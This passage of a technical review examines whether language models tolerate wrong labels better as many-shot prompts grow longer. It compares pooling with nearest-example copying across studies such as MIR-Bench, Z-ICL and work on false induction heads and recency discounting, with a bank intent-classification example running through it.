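No model gained more than 0.6 points beyond 64 examples. This is partly because Yan and colleagues looked for 300 functions on which accuracy should rise between a handful of examples and 64 or 128, so the noise test starts at about the point where the growth ends.

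Now imagine a model that spots every wrong example and ignores it. Its accuracy would depend only on how many correct examples remain:

$$\text{accuracy}(N, \varepsilon) \approx \text{clean accuracy}\big((1-\varepsilon)N\big)$$

At an error rate of 3/4, a prompt of 64 examples has 16 correct ones and a prompt of 1,024 has 256. Based on the averages in the table, this ideal model would score 46.7% with the shorter prompt and 49.7% with the longer one. The difficulty of processing a longer prompt could cancel that three-point gain, since clean accuracy at 1,024 examples is only 46.2%. A three-point difference is also easy to miss with 3,000 queries drawn from only 300 functions. Yan and colleagues could therefore have found a flat result even with a model that identified every wrong label.

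The flat result would count against pooling if accuracy with 3/4 of the labels wrong was well below the accuracy in the 16-example column. The models would then have had room to improve with 256 correct examples but failed to do so. When fewer than 1/8 of the labels were wrong, they had almost no lost accuracy to recover.

It is also unclear whether "no significant difference" refers to raw accuracy or to the loss that errors cause. It can hardly refer to raw accuracy for Mistral Large 2, whose clean accuracy fell from 40% to 25% between 64 and 1,024 examples. One wrong example in 64 can't have prevented that fall. The distinction matters because if the model's noisy accuracy had stayed the same while its clean accuracy fell this much, $R$ would have risen by more than half, which would mean that tolerance grew.

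### Distraction in longer prompts

To find out why accuracy stops rising, Yan and colleagues gave five models 16 different examples and lengthened the prompt to as many as 2,048 entries by repeating examples. They either repeated one example and showed the other 15 once each, or repeated all 16 equally often.

Prompts full of new examples did better than prompts full of repeats. The advantage grew with length up to 512 examples and then shrank, even for Gemini models whose context windows were far from full. The models were therefore combining information from many examples, although Mistral Large 2 hardly did. Repeating one of the 16 useful examples did about as well as repeating all 16, even though the other 15 were then mixed in with as many as 2,033 copies of it. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can find the informative examples, and that accuracy levels off because too much information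 distracts them as they combine it.

The repeats also rule out the simplest kind of pooling, which gives each of the 2,048 entries the same weight. A model that pooled this way would put over 99% of its weight on one example. Its $k_{\text{eff}}$, counted over distinct examples, would be 1.01, and it should have done much worse than with even repeats. The models seem to discount repeats, as anything that infers a rule should, because seeing the same input and output again adds no information about the function.

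The distraction of a longer prompt could easily hide growing tolerance of wrong labels. Each added example brings evidence, which should help a pooling model outweigh the wrong labels, but it also makes the prompt harder to use. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports a similar effect in tests that filled the context window with repeated examples after new ones ran out. Accuracy generally began to fall once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the window, most of all on abstractive summaries and complex reasoning. Yan and colleagues also found that, on straightforward functions such as the step-counting one, longer prompts confused some models and led them to make over-complicated guesses.

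Tolerance would also fail to grow if a few influential examples, like those described in *From Few to Many*, largely determined the model's answers however long the prompt was. $k_{\text{eff}}$ would then hardly rise as examples were added, and a wrong label on any of those few could still mislead the model.

### Noise at a single prompt length

Several studies vary only the noise rate, so they can't show whether tolerance grows with the number of examples. The shape of their curves can still help distinguish pooling from copying. If a model pools its examples, accuracy should stay flat and then drop steeply as the noise rate rises, whereas if it copies the single closest example, accuracy should fall in a straight line.

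*From Compression to Expression* (2025) shows the clearest flat stretch, with accuracy hardly changing until 40% of the input-output pairs were wrong and then falling rapidly. The researchers also measured how much a model's internal representations of one task spread out, relative to the distance between different tasks. More wrong labels made the tasks harder to tell apart in every layer. A single wrong demonstration disturbed the representation most at the next demonstration, and the disturbance faded as correct ones followed. We would expect this if the model keeps a running estimate of the task and each example shifts it a little. If tolerance grows with $N$, accuracy in longer prompts should stay flat until more than 40% of the pairs are wrong.

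On real tasks, the drop comes earlier. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* replaced the outputs of some demonstrations with outputs chosen at random from others. Performance held up well when fewer than 25% of the demonstrations were altered, but declined clearly above that. The decline was worst for translation from English into languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Ewe. The researchers suggest that the models are less proficient in these languages and so depend more on the examples.

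That explanation fits the view that models rely on their priors. A model that already translates French well can ignore a few nonsensical French examples, so its robustness shows little about how it combines examples. But a model that pools its examples would also be fragile in Bemba. If a word occurs in only one or two examples, no majority can correct a mistake in them, and adding sentences helps only if they repeat that word. The same problem arises with 77 intents and 77 examples, an average of one example per intent.

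The actual noise rate can be lower than the nominal one because the procedure, as the researchers describe it, doesn't prevent a swapped output from being correct by chance. On a task with four equally common answers, a quarter of the swaps would change nothing, so a nominal noise rate of 25% would mean an actual rate of about 19%. With the 77 intents of BANKING77, the difference is negligible.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) tests much higher noise rates, replacing up to 75% of correct multiple-choice answers with wrong ones. It compares ordinary in-context learning with methods that train part of the prompt's internal representation. The paper's own method, CT-KV, starts from the stored representation of the demonstrations and adjusts it by training, and it performed best at every noise rate. One of the two benchmarks was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options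 each. If each wrong option is equally likely, MMLU labels with 75% noise carry no information about the right answer, because all four options appear equally often whichever one is correct. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from what the model already knew.

In a separate test without noise, the researchers varied the number of examples from 4 to 16 on one benchmark and from 16 to 64 on MMLU. CT-KV improved with more examples, while ordinary in-context learning improved little on the first benchmark. They didn't vary noise and the number of examples together, so it remains open whether either method tolerates more errors when given more examples.

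*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) mislabelled up to 12 of the 24 demonstrations in the prompt. Its researchers conclude that the model relies less on the pairing of inputs and labels than on other aspects of the demonstrations, and they note that Min and colleagues found something similar. Both this model and Min and colleagues' MetaICL were trained specifically for in-context learning, which may explain the similarity.

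### Small transformers that outlast the noise

The best evidence that tolerance can grow comes from small transformers trained on numerical problems. For linear functions of $d$ inputs, theory gives the growth exactly. With bell-curve inputs and errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, least squares has an average squared error, divided by $d$, of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N-d-1}$$

once $N$ is larger than $d+1$. With 20 inputs and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.053 after 40 examples and 0.013 after 100. Put the other way round, someone who can accept a fixed error can accept about twice as large a $\sigma$ with 100 examples as with 40.

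Cheng and colleagues plotted their transformer's error against the number of examples, up to 100, at several levels of noise. They added noise only to the examples and scored the answers against the true function. With fewer than 20 examples, the transformer did about as well as least squares. Beyond 20, its error fell quickly, and with bell-curve or uniform noise it did better than the simpler methods, including an average over the nearest neighbours. In this setting, extra examples help a transformer compensate for errors in the examples, although large errors remained harder to compensate for.

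But the transformer did worse than the simple methods, and worse than always predicting zero, on salt-and-pepper noise (the kind most like a wrong label) and on noise that scales with the output. Cheng and colleagues suspect that transformers don't generalise well to noise very different from the kinds common in natural data. So we can't assume that the growth in tolerance seen with bell-curve errors carries over to the bank's prompt, where a label is either right or completely wrong.

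*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) comes closer, because its small transformers sort inputs into two classes and its noise consists of flipped labels. With 20% of the context labels flipped, the model learned to reproduce the demonstrations' flipped labels but still classified new inputs perfectly. It also generalised well with 40% flipped. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, meaning that a model fits the errors in its data but still predicts well on new inputs.

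This result is directly relevant to the test in which Bertsch and colleagues included the queries among the demonstrations. A network can copy the label of an identical input but use the wider pattern for a new one, so copying on exact repeats doesn't necessarily mean copying on near-duplicates.

The query labels in those runs were clean. When the researchers applied noise more evenly to context and query labels, they generally found benign overfitting easier to observe. But the model could fail when the inputs had many dimensions and the signal did not grow with the number of dimensions. In one configuration with 20% noise, it reached 75% accuracy on the context labels but only about 50% on new inputs, no better than guessing.

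### Examples that a model has labelled itself

In practice, many-shot prompts increasingly contain wrong labels because a model wrote them. Labelling thousands of examples by hand is expensive, so *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and other papers propose filling the prompt with labels from a model. *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple version of this beats prompts with true labels in zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot settings, and that performance scaled consistently with the number of self-labelled examples. A version that refines the labels over several rounds improved classification by up to a further 6.8%.

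An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), reported the best performance with more than 1,000 demonstrations. The published abstract makes only the vaguer claim of consistent scaling. Self-generated labels probably beat true labels partly because there are more of them. A zero-shot setting has no true labels, so the comparison there must be with a prompt that contains no examples.

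Does a gain beyond 1,000 imperfect examples show that the model is averaging out the errors? Probably not, because a model's own errors are correlated. It tends to mislabel similar messages in the same way. If the errors of any two examples have a correlation of $\rho$, an equal vote among $N$ examples is only as reliable, measured by its variance, as a vote among

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 64 examples count as 8.8 and 1,000 count as 9.9. The limit is 10, however long the prompt gets, so almost all of the tolerance has arrived by 64 examples.

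In the bank's prompt, 20 wrong labels spread evenly over ten intents leave 18 correct ones in each, and pooling gets every intent right. But if the 20 wrong labels come from a model that labels every "pending top up" message "top up failed", pooling gets that whole intent wrong, which is one query in ten. Adding more labels from the same model never fixes this. A copier would make the same mistakes, so this kind of noise is also a poor way to tell the views apart.

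If accuracy still rises, the extra examples must be helping in some other way, perhaps by covering more kinds of message or making the task clearer. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* suggests how large such gains are. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write the inputs and outputs of 3,000 new examples for each task, then kept the half that the model rated best. Adding these to the original examples raised average classification accuracy from 53.9% to 56.0%. Accuracy was 54.8% without the filter and 53.1% with only the generated examples. So lower-quality examples can help in large numbers, but filtering out the worst of them accounted for more than half of the gain.

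### Models that can look for errors

Unlike earlier models, a reasoning model could handle wrong labels by writing out a candidate rule, checking it against each example, discarding the examples that don't fit and trying again. If it did this well, only the number of correct examples would matter, and a long prompt could contain many wrong labels with little loss of accuracy.

*MIR-Bench* provides little evidence on this. Its one exception, o1-mini at 1,024 examples, is a reasoning model, but o1-preview showed nothing similar. In another test, with correct examples, Yan and colleagues made all 15 models write an analysis before answering. Most did worse than when they answered directly, and the gap widened with the number of examples. GPT-4o mini and the o1 models were exceptions. Telling the other models to check each example might therefore have done more harm than good. The paper appeared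 in February 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on the much stronger reasoning models released since.

Explicit checking would also make results harder to interpret on tasks like the bank's. A reasoning model can tell from the words alone that a message about a missing top-up shouldn't have the label "lost or stolen card", and throw the example out. It would then look extremely tolerant of wrong labels without pooling any examples. If the labels were arbitrary symbols, it would have to compare the messages with one another, and its tolerance should then depend on how many there are.

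The table sets out how far each of the main experiments tests for growth.

| Study | Task | Models | Examples in the prompt | Wrong labels | Did tolerance grow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues | Inferring a hidden function | 15 large language models | 64, 256 and 1,024 | Outputs borrowed from other inputs, 1/64 to 3/4 | No, with o1-mini at 1,024 an unexplained exception; little room to grow |
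| *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* | Several, including low-resource translation | Long-context models | Not crossed with noise | Outputs swapped between demonstrations | Not tested; robust below 25% noise |
| Gu and colleagues | Classification, among others | Large language models | Best above 1,000 in the 2025 version | The model's own mistakes | Accuracy rose, but the noise rate was not under control |
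| Cheng and colleagues | Linear functions of 20 inputs | Small transformers trained for the task | Up to 100 | Random numerical errors | Yes for bell-curve and uniform noise; poor results with salt-and-pepper noise |
| *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* | Multiple-choice questions | Language models with and without a trained prompt | 4 to 64, in a separate test | Wrong options, up to 75% | Not tested |
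| Wang, Tse and Zhu | Classification | Seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Short prompts, with most gains in the first eight examples | Varying shares of incorrect labels | Accuracy rose with three quarters correct, which copying could also explain |

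## Do errors fall where the closest examples are mislabelled?

Average accuracy hides which queries a model gets wrong. Suppose the bank puts 1,000 queries to a model, and for 100 of them the closest demonstration has a wrong label. Two models could make the same number of mistakes in different places:

| | Errors where the closest label is wrong (100 queries) | Errors where it is right (900 queries) | Total |
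| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that copies | 93 | 27 | 120 |
| A model that pools | 12 | 108 | 120 |

Both are 88% accurate. What separates them is the difference between the two error rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{error} \mid \text{closest label wrong}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{closest label right})$$

This is 90 points for the first model and zero for the second. If a model copies the closest label on a share $c$ of queries and ignores it on the rest, $\Delta$ equals $c$, as long as the closest demonstration really belongs under the query's label. In an equal vote among $k$ demonstrations ($k$ odd) with two labels, the closest one matters only when the others are tied, so

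$$\Delta = \binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\,\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]^{(k-1)/2}$$

When there are two possible labels and 30% of examples are mislabelled, a model that copies the closest example has an error rate 100 percentage points higher when that example is mislabelled than when it is correct. The gap falls to 26 points if the model takes the majority label of the closest five examples, and to 4 points if it uses the closest nineteen. When there are many labels, the model's wrong answers can also help show whether it copied the closest example. If the closest message is labelled "lost or stolen card" and the model wrongly answers "pending top up", it did not copy that label.

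The comparison works only if the experimenter assigns the wrong labels at random. Clerks tend to mislabel unclear messages, and queries that resemble those messages are probably unclear too, so even a pooling model would make more errors on those queries.

Nobody seems to have reported $\Delta$ for a many-shot prompt, but a few experiments with short prompts come close to measuring it.

### The copying effect

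Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, found that a model's prediction leans heavily towards the label of any example very similar to the query, which they called the copying effect. They gave GPT-J prompts of 16 examples from three sets of customer reviews. When they chose the examples at random, the model did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, as Min and colleagues had found. When they chose the reviews most similar to the query, it did much worse with random labels.

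This comparison shows that labels matter more when the examples are close. It doesn't show that one example dominates, because all 16 examples were close and had random labels. A model that pools its examples and weights them by similarity would behave the same way.

Their other experiment isolates a single label. They put the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right label or the wrong one, and counted how often the model repeated it:

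| Label on the identical example | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The task had two labels, so repeating a wrong label means making an error. GPT-J's error rate was therefore 73.9% when the identical example had the wrong label and 9.2% when it had the right one, a $\Delta$ of about 65 points. GPT-NeoX's $\Delta$ was 76 points. An equal vote among 15 examples can't produce a $\Delta$ above 21 points at any noise rate, so the identical example had far more weight than an equal share. These figures come from the channel method, which Min and colleagues also used.

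Text that is merely similar to the query has a less consistent effect. To build prompts without labelled data, Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large text collection and labelled them at random. On one set of customer reviews, GPT-J scored 73.2% with no examples, 77.8% with random sentences and 62.1% with the sentences most similar to the query. But on Amazon reviews, random and similar sentences did about equally well (81.8% and 81.6%), and on a five-grade version of the same task the similar ones did better. The average difference between random and similar sentences, over the six datasets that the collection covers well, disappeared when the model scored labels directly instead of using the channel method.

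To keep the model from copying labels, they replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in its source text, and labelled the examples with synonyms of the answer words ("good" and "bad" instead of "great" and "terrible"). With both changes, the score on the customer reviews rose from 62.1% to 80.1%. The model could still learn from the examples what kind of text and answer to expect, but their labels were no longer answers it could copy word for word.

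### What the model knows about the task

Whether a model follows a wrong label on a near match also depends on how well it recognises the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on eight models of 1.6 to 40 billion parameters and sorted the tasks by whether the models recognised them. They judged recognition from the model's internal representation at the label tokens. For example, when a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, "capital" is the top-ranked word at one of Llama 2's middle layers, though it is not one of the labels. When the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, "capital" no longer ranks highly at any layer.

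The prompts for three recognised tasks (film reviews, capitals and the colours of objects) contained six examples, one of which was the query itself. When that example had a wrong label, the models did worse than with no similar example, but they didn't always repeat the label. Smaller models tended to repeat it, while larger ones tended to answer from what they had learned in training.

The models mostly repeated the wrong label on two tasks they did not recognise, sorting questions by type and messages by emotion, with 12 examples in the prompt. The larger models did so almost every time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at identifying the similar example. When no example was similar, the models mostly gave the label of the first example in the prompt.

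These results complicate the advice to test with arbitrary labels. Replacing "top up failed" with a symbol may turn a task the model recognises into one it doesn't, and copying is strongest on tasks it doesn't recognise. A test with symbols could therefore show more copying than the bank would see with its ordinary labels.

The results also don't rule out pooling. With 12 examples and six types of question, each type has two examples on average. If one of the two is the query itself with a wrong label, only the other supports the right answer, and it isn't similar to the query. Even a model that pooled with a mild preference for similar examples might follow the wrong label.

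Zhao and colleagues also tested which kinds of similarity affect a model's choice of label. They used three examples, each with its own arbitrary label. One paraphrased the query, one used similar words to say the opposite, and one was chosen at random. The models were much more likely to choose the label of either of the first two than that of the random example, and only slightly more likely to choose the paraphrase's label than that of the example with similar wording. So for the query about the missing top-up, a message such as "Topped up this morning, balance moved straight away" could influence a model's choice almost as much as a real complaint. An experimenter who identifies the closest example by meaning alone might therefore check the wrong one.

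Copying can also mislead a model when every label is correct. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four instruction-tuned models, including two versions of GPT-3.5. They gave the models five correctly labelled examples, all from classes other than the query's. Examples chosen for their similarity to the query did more harm than examples chosen at random. When all the examples came from the query's own class, similar ones helped more than random ones. They conclude that the models tend to follow the labels of similar examples.

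However, none of the examples from other classes had the right answer as its label, so pooling would fail here too. Most of the nine datasets had two labels, and on those all five examples had the same wrong label. Giving every example the same label can by itself push a model towards that label, as Liu found with his "cat" prompts. The only evidence for an effect of similarity is the extra harm from choosing similar examples.

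### Noisy answers in text generation

Most experiments with wrong labels use classification, where the model can often guess the answer from the label names. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested tasks where the model has to write the answer: general knowledge questions, questions about a passage, and code. They made 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the pool of examples wrong. Some wrong answers came from a different task, so they were unrelated to the question, and others were plausible answers written by GPT-4.

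Averaging Llama 2 7B's exact-match scores over the six datasets gives these figures:

| Wrong answers in the pool | Random examples, unrelated errors | Similar examples, unrelated errors | Random examples, plausible errors | Similar examples, plausible errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.9 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 42.6 |
| 20% | 30.6 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 39.5 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 35.3 |
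| 60% | 14.4 | 15.4 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Choosing similar examples beats choosing random ones by 6.7 points when the answers are clean, but by only 1 point when 60% of the answers are wrong and unrelated. On GeoQuery, one of the two code tasks, it goes from 16 points better than random choice to 4 points worse. Similar questions there probably have similar code as their answers, so the model can copy more from those answers, and its score drops more when they are wrong.

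With unrelated errors and similar examples, the model kept 79%, 59% and 36% of its clean score at 20%, 40% and 60% noise. A model that copied a single example would keep 80%, 60% and 40%. I wouldn't put much weight on this agreement, because the share kept at 60% noise ranges from 23% to 51% across the datasets. The figures for random examples are also nearly the same (85%, 62% and 40%), although a model can't answer one general knowledge question by copying the answer to another. The model might instead be copying how an example's answer relates to its question, and so give an unrelated answer if the example does.

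With noisy answers, prompts of eight examples generally did worse than prompts of two, while with clean answers more examples helped. If models pooled their examples, the longer prompts should have done better at 20% and 40% noise. They may have done worse because a single bad example is enough to disturb the model. At 40% noise, 36% of two-example prompts have no wrong answers, compared with less than 2% of eight-example prompts.

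Gao and colleagues also tested a 2.7-billion-parameter model on two classification tasks, film reviews and news topics. Wrong labels barely affected performance when they chose examples at random, but reduced it considerably when they chose examples similar to the input. Lyu and colleagues had found the same pattern with another model, so it probably isn't specific to one set-up.

### Repairing suspect examples

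To reduce the damage, Gao and colleagues replace suspicious examples before the model answers. Their method, local perplexity ranking, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity}(z) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{i} \log p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the example's input and answer together, and $z_i$ is its $i$-th token. Wrong answers tend to raise the perplexity, but so do hard questions, so a correct answer to a mathematical question can have a higher perplexity than a wrong answer about daily life. The method therefore compares each chosen example only with its four nearest neighbours in the pool, which are probably about as hard. If the example's perplexity ranks in the higher half of the five, the method replaces the example with its nearest neighbour from the lower half.

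With similar examples and 60% unrelated errors, this method raised the average score from 15.4 to 26.9. With clean answers it made almost no difference. The replacements are close to the originals, so most of the improvement must come from better answers, not from a change of topic. The method works less well as noise increases, because at least one of the five examples must be clean. This is true 92% of the time at 60% noise, but only 41% of the time at 90% noise. On four of the datasets, the gain fell from 10 points at 60% noise to less than 1 at 90%.

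Kang and colleagues instead correct the labels before prompting the large model. They train GPT-2, a small language model, on the clean tenth of a dataset to correct the labels of ten noisy demonstrations together. This kept accuracy roughly steady up to 50% noise on most of their tasks.

One of their results shows how much the kind of error matters. On film reviews with five grades and 10% label noise, the corrector reduced the share of correct labels from 90% to 67%. Yet in one comparison with similar examples, correction raised a 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.6% to 36.8%. The corrector's mistakes are probably mild, such as "good" for "great", while random noise can turn "great" into "terrible".

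Both methods work outside the model that gives the answer, so they don't show how that model weighs its examples. But local perplexity ranking raises the question of why wrong answers still influence Llama 2's output when the model assigns them a lower probability than the right ones.

### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models for the point at which false labels begin to determine the predictions. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations, and permuted the labels so that all examples of one class had the label of another. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the label that the permutation assigned to the query's class.

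The logit lens applies a model's final decoding step to the output of each layer, which shows what the model would answer at that point. Measured this way, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and permuted labels. It then diverged sharply, in GPT-J between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Removing the layers after the 16th raised accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much. With correct labels, removing the layers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

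They then looked for the heads responsible. They use the term "false induction head" for a head that attends to labels following inputs of the query's class and makes those labels more likely. They scored each head on a toy task by how much attention it gave to labels of the matching class, minus the average for the other classes. Removing GPT-J's top five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads had hardly any effect.

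Permuting the labels relabels each class consistently, so a model that pools its examples would also answer "sport" for "beet" if every vegetable were labelled "sport". Halawi and colleagues also tested prompts in which half the labels were correct and half permuted, which is closer to noise. GPT-J's accuracy was then 12 points lower than with correct labels. Removing the five heads closed only about 15% of that gap, and on some datasets it widened the gap.

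The heads are also less like nearest-neighbour copiers than their name suggests. In the toy task, a head processing "beet" attended to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all in the same class, and not just to the label of the most similar vegetable. Spreading attention over every example of a class amounts to a majority vote among their labels. In the bank example, the 18 correct labels for failed top-ups would therefore outweigh the two wrong ones, even though the head works by copying.

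*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tests this more directly. In one experiment, it replaced the sentence in one of six demonstrations with a sentence from the other class but kept the label, making that label wrong. This reduced the odds of the correct answer about eighteenfold in one model, but only by about a fifth in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the odds by 8%, so the exact wording of each example mattered little compared with its class. However, the sentences were not near-duplicates of the query, and the tasks had only two easily distinguished classes, such as animals and food.

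The study also found that each label-fetching head gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to examples of the matching class, so adding more of them leaves less for each. If this held beyond the study's dozen demonstrations, one wrong label could take a third of that attention in a class of three examples, but would take 1% in a class of a hundred.

### Why copying in short prompts may not carry over

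No published many-shot experiment seems to have mislabelled only the demonstrations closest to each query. The studies by Gao and Kang and their colleagues, like *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, corrupt examples in a pool at random. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) comes closer because it changes the labels of retrieved examples and compares the language model with a plain vote among the same neighbours. That comparison can show whether the model does more than count nearby labels, but it covers only examples that a search tool has already selected.

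The copying that Lyu and colleagues measured could fade in a long prompt just because the weight is spread over more examples. If the identical example has 65% of the weight in a prompt of 16 examples and the other 15 share the rest equally, it has about 28 times the weight of each of the others. At the same ratio, its share would fall to 12% in a prompt of 200 and to 3% in a prompt of 1,000. Both are well below the share of about 44% at which one wrong neighbour would flip a two-label answer at 10% noise.

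But the ratio may change. In longer prompts, attention could become sharper, and the closest example is usually more similar to the query. Model size and training also matter. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, larger models copied less on tasks they recognised and more on tasks they didn't.

The closest thing to a many-shot result is a test in which Bertsch and colleagues included the queries themselves among 100 demonstrations. The exact repeat nearly always determined the answer. But every example kept its original label, so other messages with the same intent mostly supported the same answer, and the model seldom had to choose between the repeat and the majority.

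## Does it matter where in the prompt the wrong labels stand?

The clerk's 20 wrong labels could be scattered through the bank's prompt, or they could be on the last 20 messages because the clerk got tired. Equal pooling predicts the same answers in both cases, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Copying by similarity does too, because a message's position doesn't affect how similar it is to the new message. If moving the wrong labels changes a model's answers, neither view is right in its simple form.

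### A model that favours recent examples

The smallest change to pooling that makes position matter is to let weight fall with distance from the query. Suppose each step back multiplies a demonstration's weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The effective number of examples is then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1+\gamma^N}$$

The second fraction approaches 1 as the prompt grows, so $k_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 9.2 with 10 examples and 18.8 with 50, and it never exceeds 19. On a two-label task where every example bears on the answer, this model tolerates a little over 30% random noise with either 100 or 1,000 examples. A model can therefore pool its examples without tolerating more noise as the prompt grows, which is another possible explanation for the flat result in *MIR-Bench*.

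The table shows the share of the total weight that ten wrong labels hold in a prompt of 100 examples. If the model weighted all examples equally, that share would be 10% wherever the wrong labels stood.

| $\gamma$ | Last ten | Middle ten | First ten | Limit of $k_{\text{eff}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | practically zero | practically zero | 3 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 0.6% | 0.005% | 19 |
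| 0.99 | 15% | 9.6% | 6.1% | 199 |
| 0.999 | 10.5% | 10% | 9.6% | 1,999 |

With two labels and $\gamma = 0.9$, ten wrong labels at the end of the prompt outvote the 90 correct ones before them, while ten at the start have almost no effect.

The same discount has a stronger effect when there are many labels. If the bank's ten intents are evenly mixed, messages about failed top-ups stand about ten places apart, and each has $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the weight of the next one. The latest message has 65% of the weight within its intent, so its label alone determines the answer. At 10% random noise, the model would be wrong on about 10% of queries, as would a model that copies the closest message.

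The two kinds of model would get different queries wrong, though. The bank uses the same prompt for every query, so if the latest message about a failed top-up has the wrong label, a model that relies on the latest example would get every query about failed top-ups wrong, while a copying model's mistakes would depend on how the customer words the query.

### How strongly models discount older evidence

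Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, fitted this kind of discount to eight small open models. Each model read a sequence of 100 coin flips and gave its probability that the next flip would be heads. The coin favoured heads three to one for the first 50 flips and tails three to one for the rest. The table gives the best-fitting $\gamma$ and, in brackets, the limit of $k_{\text{eff}}$ that it implies.

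| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.9) | 0.31 (1.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (15.8) | 0.47 (2.7) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (5.5) | 0.91 (21.4) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (15.4) | |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 (2.0) | |

In four of the eight models, $\gamma$ is below one half, so the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones together, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. They also conclude that instruction-tuned models generally discount more, which holds for Gemma and Llama, but the instruction-tuned Mistral discounts less.

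Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran similar tests on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, using rolls of a loaded die and numbers drawn from a bell curve. They too found a $\gamma$ clearly below 1 for every model.

Both studies changed the source halfway through the sequence, which probably lowered $\gamma$. When a coin changes, a good reasoner should discount the old flips, so the fitted values partly reflect a sensible response to the task. Randomly scattered wrong labels give no such reason to discount earlier examples. Gupta and colleagues also tested coins that didn't change, and found that even 100 flips did not bring Llama 3.1 8B all the way to the true bias. Either a short memory or a persistent prior in favour of heads, which all their models had, would explain that.

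The two studies differ on whether a model's attention weights are related to how much it discounts past evidence. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a stretch of flips received and the quality of the model's estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B on the die, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and the model's departure from the best-fitting discounted rule. They measured this step by step through one kind of sequence, so both quantities could be changing as the sequence gets longer without one causing the other.

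Discounts this steep can't apply when models classify messages using a long prompt. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the last 50 demonstrations have 99.5% of the weight, and 50 random BANKING77 messages cover only about half of the 77 intents. Yet the 80,000-token Llama 2 reached 88% with 1,750 random examples. Giving similar messages more weight couldn't offset this discount, because before similarity is counted, a message 1,000 places back would have about $10^{-46}$ of the weight of the latest one. If models favour recent examples when they classify text, $\gamma$ must be much closer to 1.

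### The order of correctly labelled examples

Most research on position keeps every label correct and changes the order. Early work with short prompts found large order effects. According to Kossen and colleagues, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that models favour labels that appear often near the query. Cobbina and Zhou (2025) report in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* that Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same demonstrations could raise or lower accuracy by about 15%. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models give less weight to information in the middle of a long prompt.

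Position seems to matter less in longer prompts. When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations, the share of predictions that changed at 1,000 shots was less than half the share at 10 on all five classification datasets. A model that steeply discounts examples by position should show the opposite, because shuffling ten examples only redistributes weight among the same ten, while shuffling 1,000 replaces nearly all the examples that count. However, part of the fall may be due to much higher accuracy at 1,000 shots, since a model that gets most queries right has fewer predictions close enough to change.

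*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* compared random order with two others, one with the most similar examples first and one with them last. The average scores hardly differed:

| Task | Lowest of the three orders | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| Reasoning | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Translation | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Summarisation | 30.7 | 31.0 |

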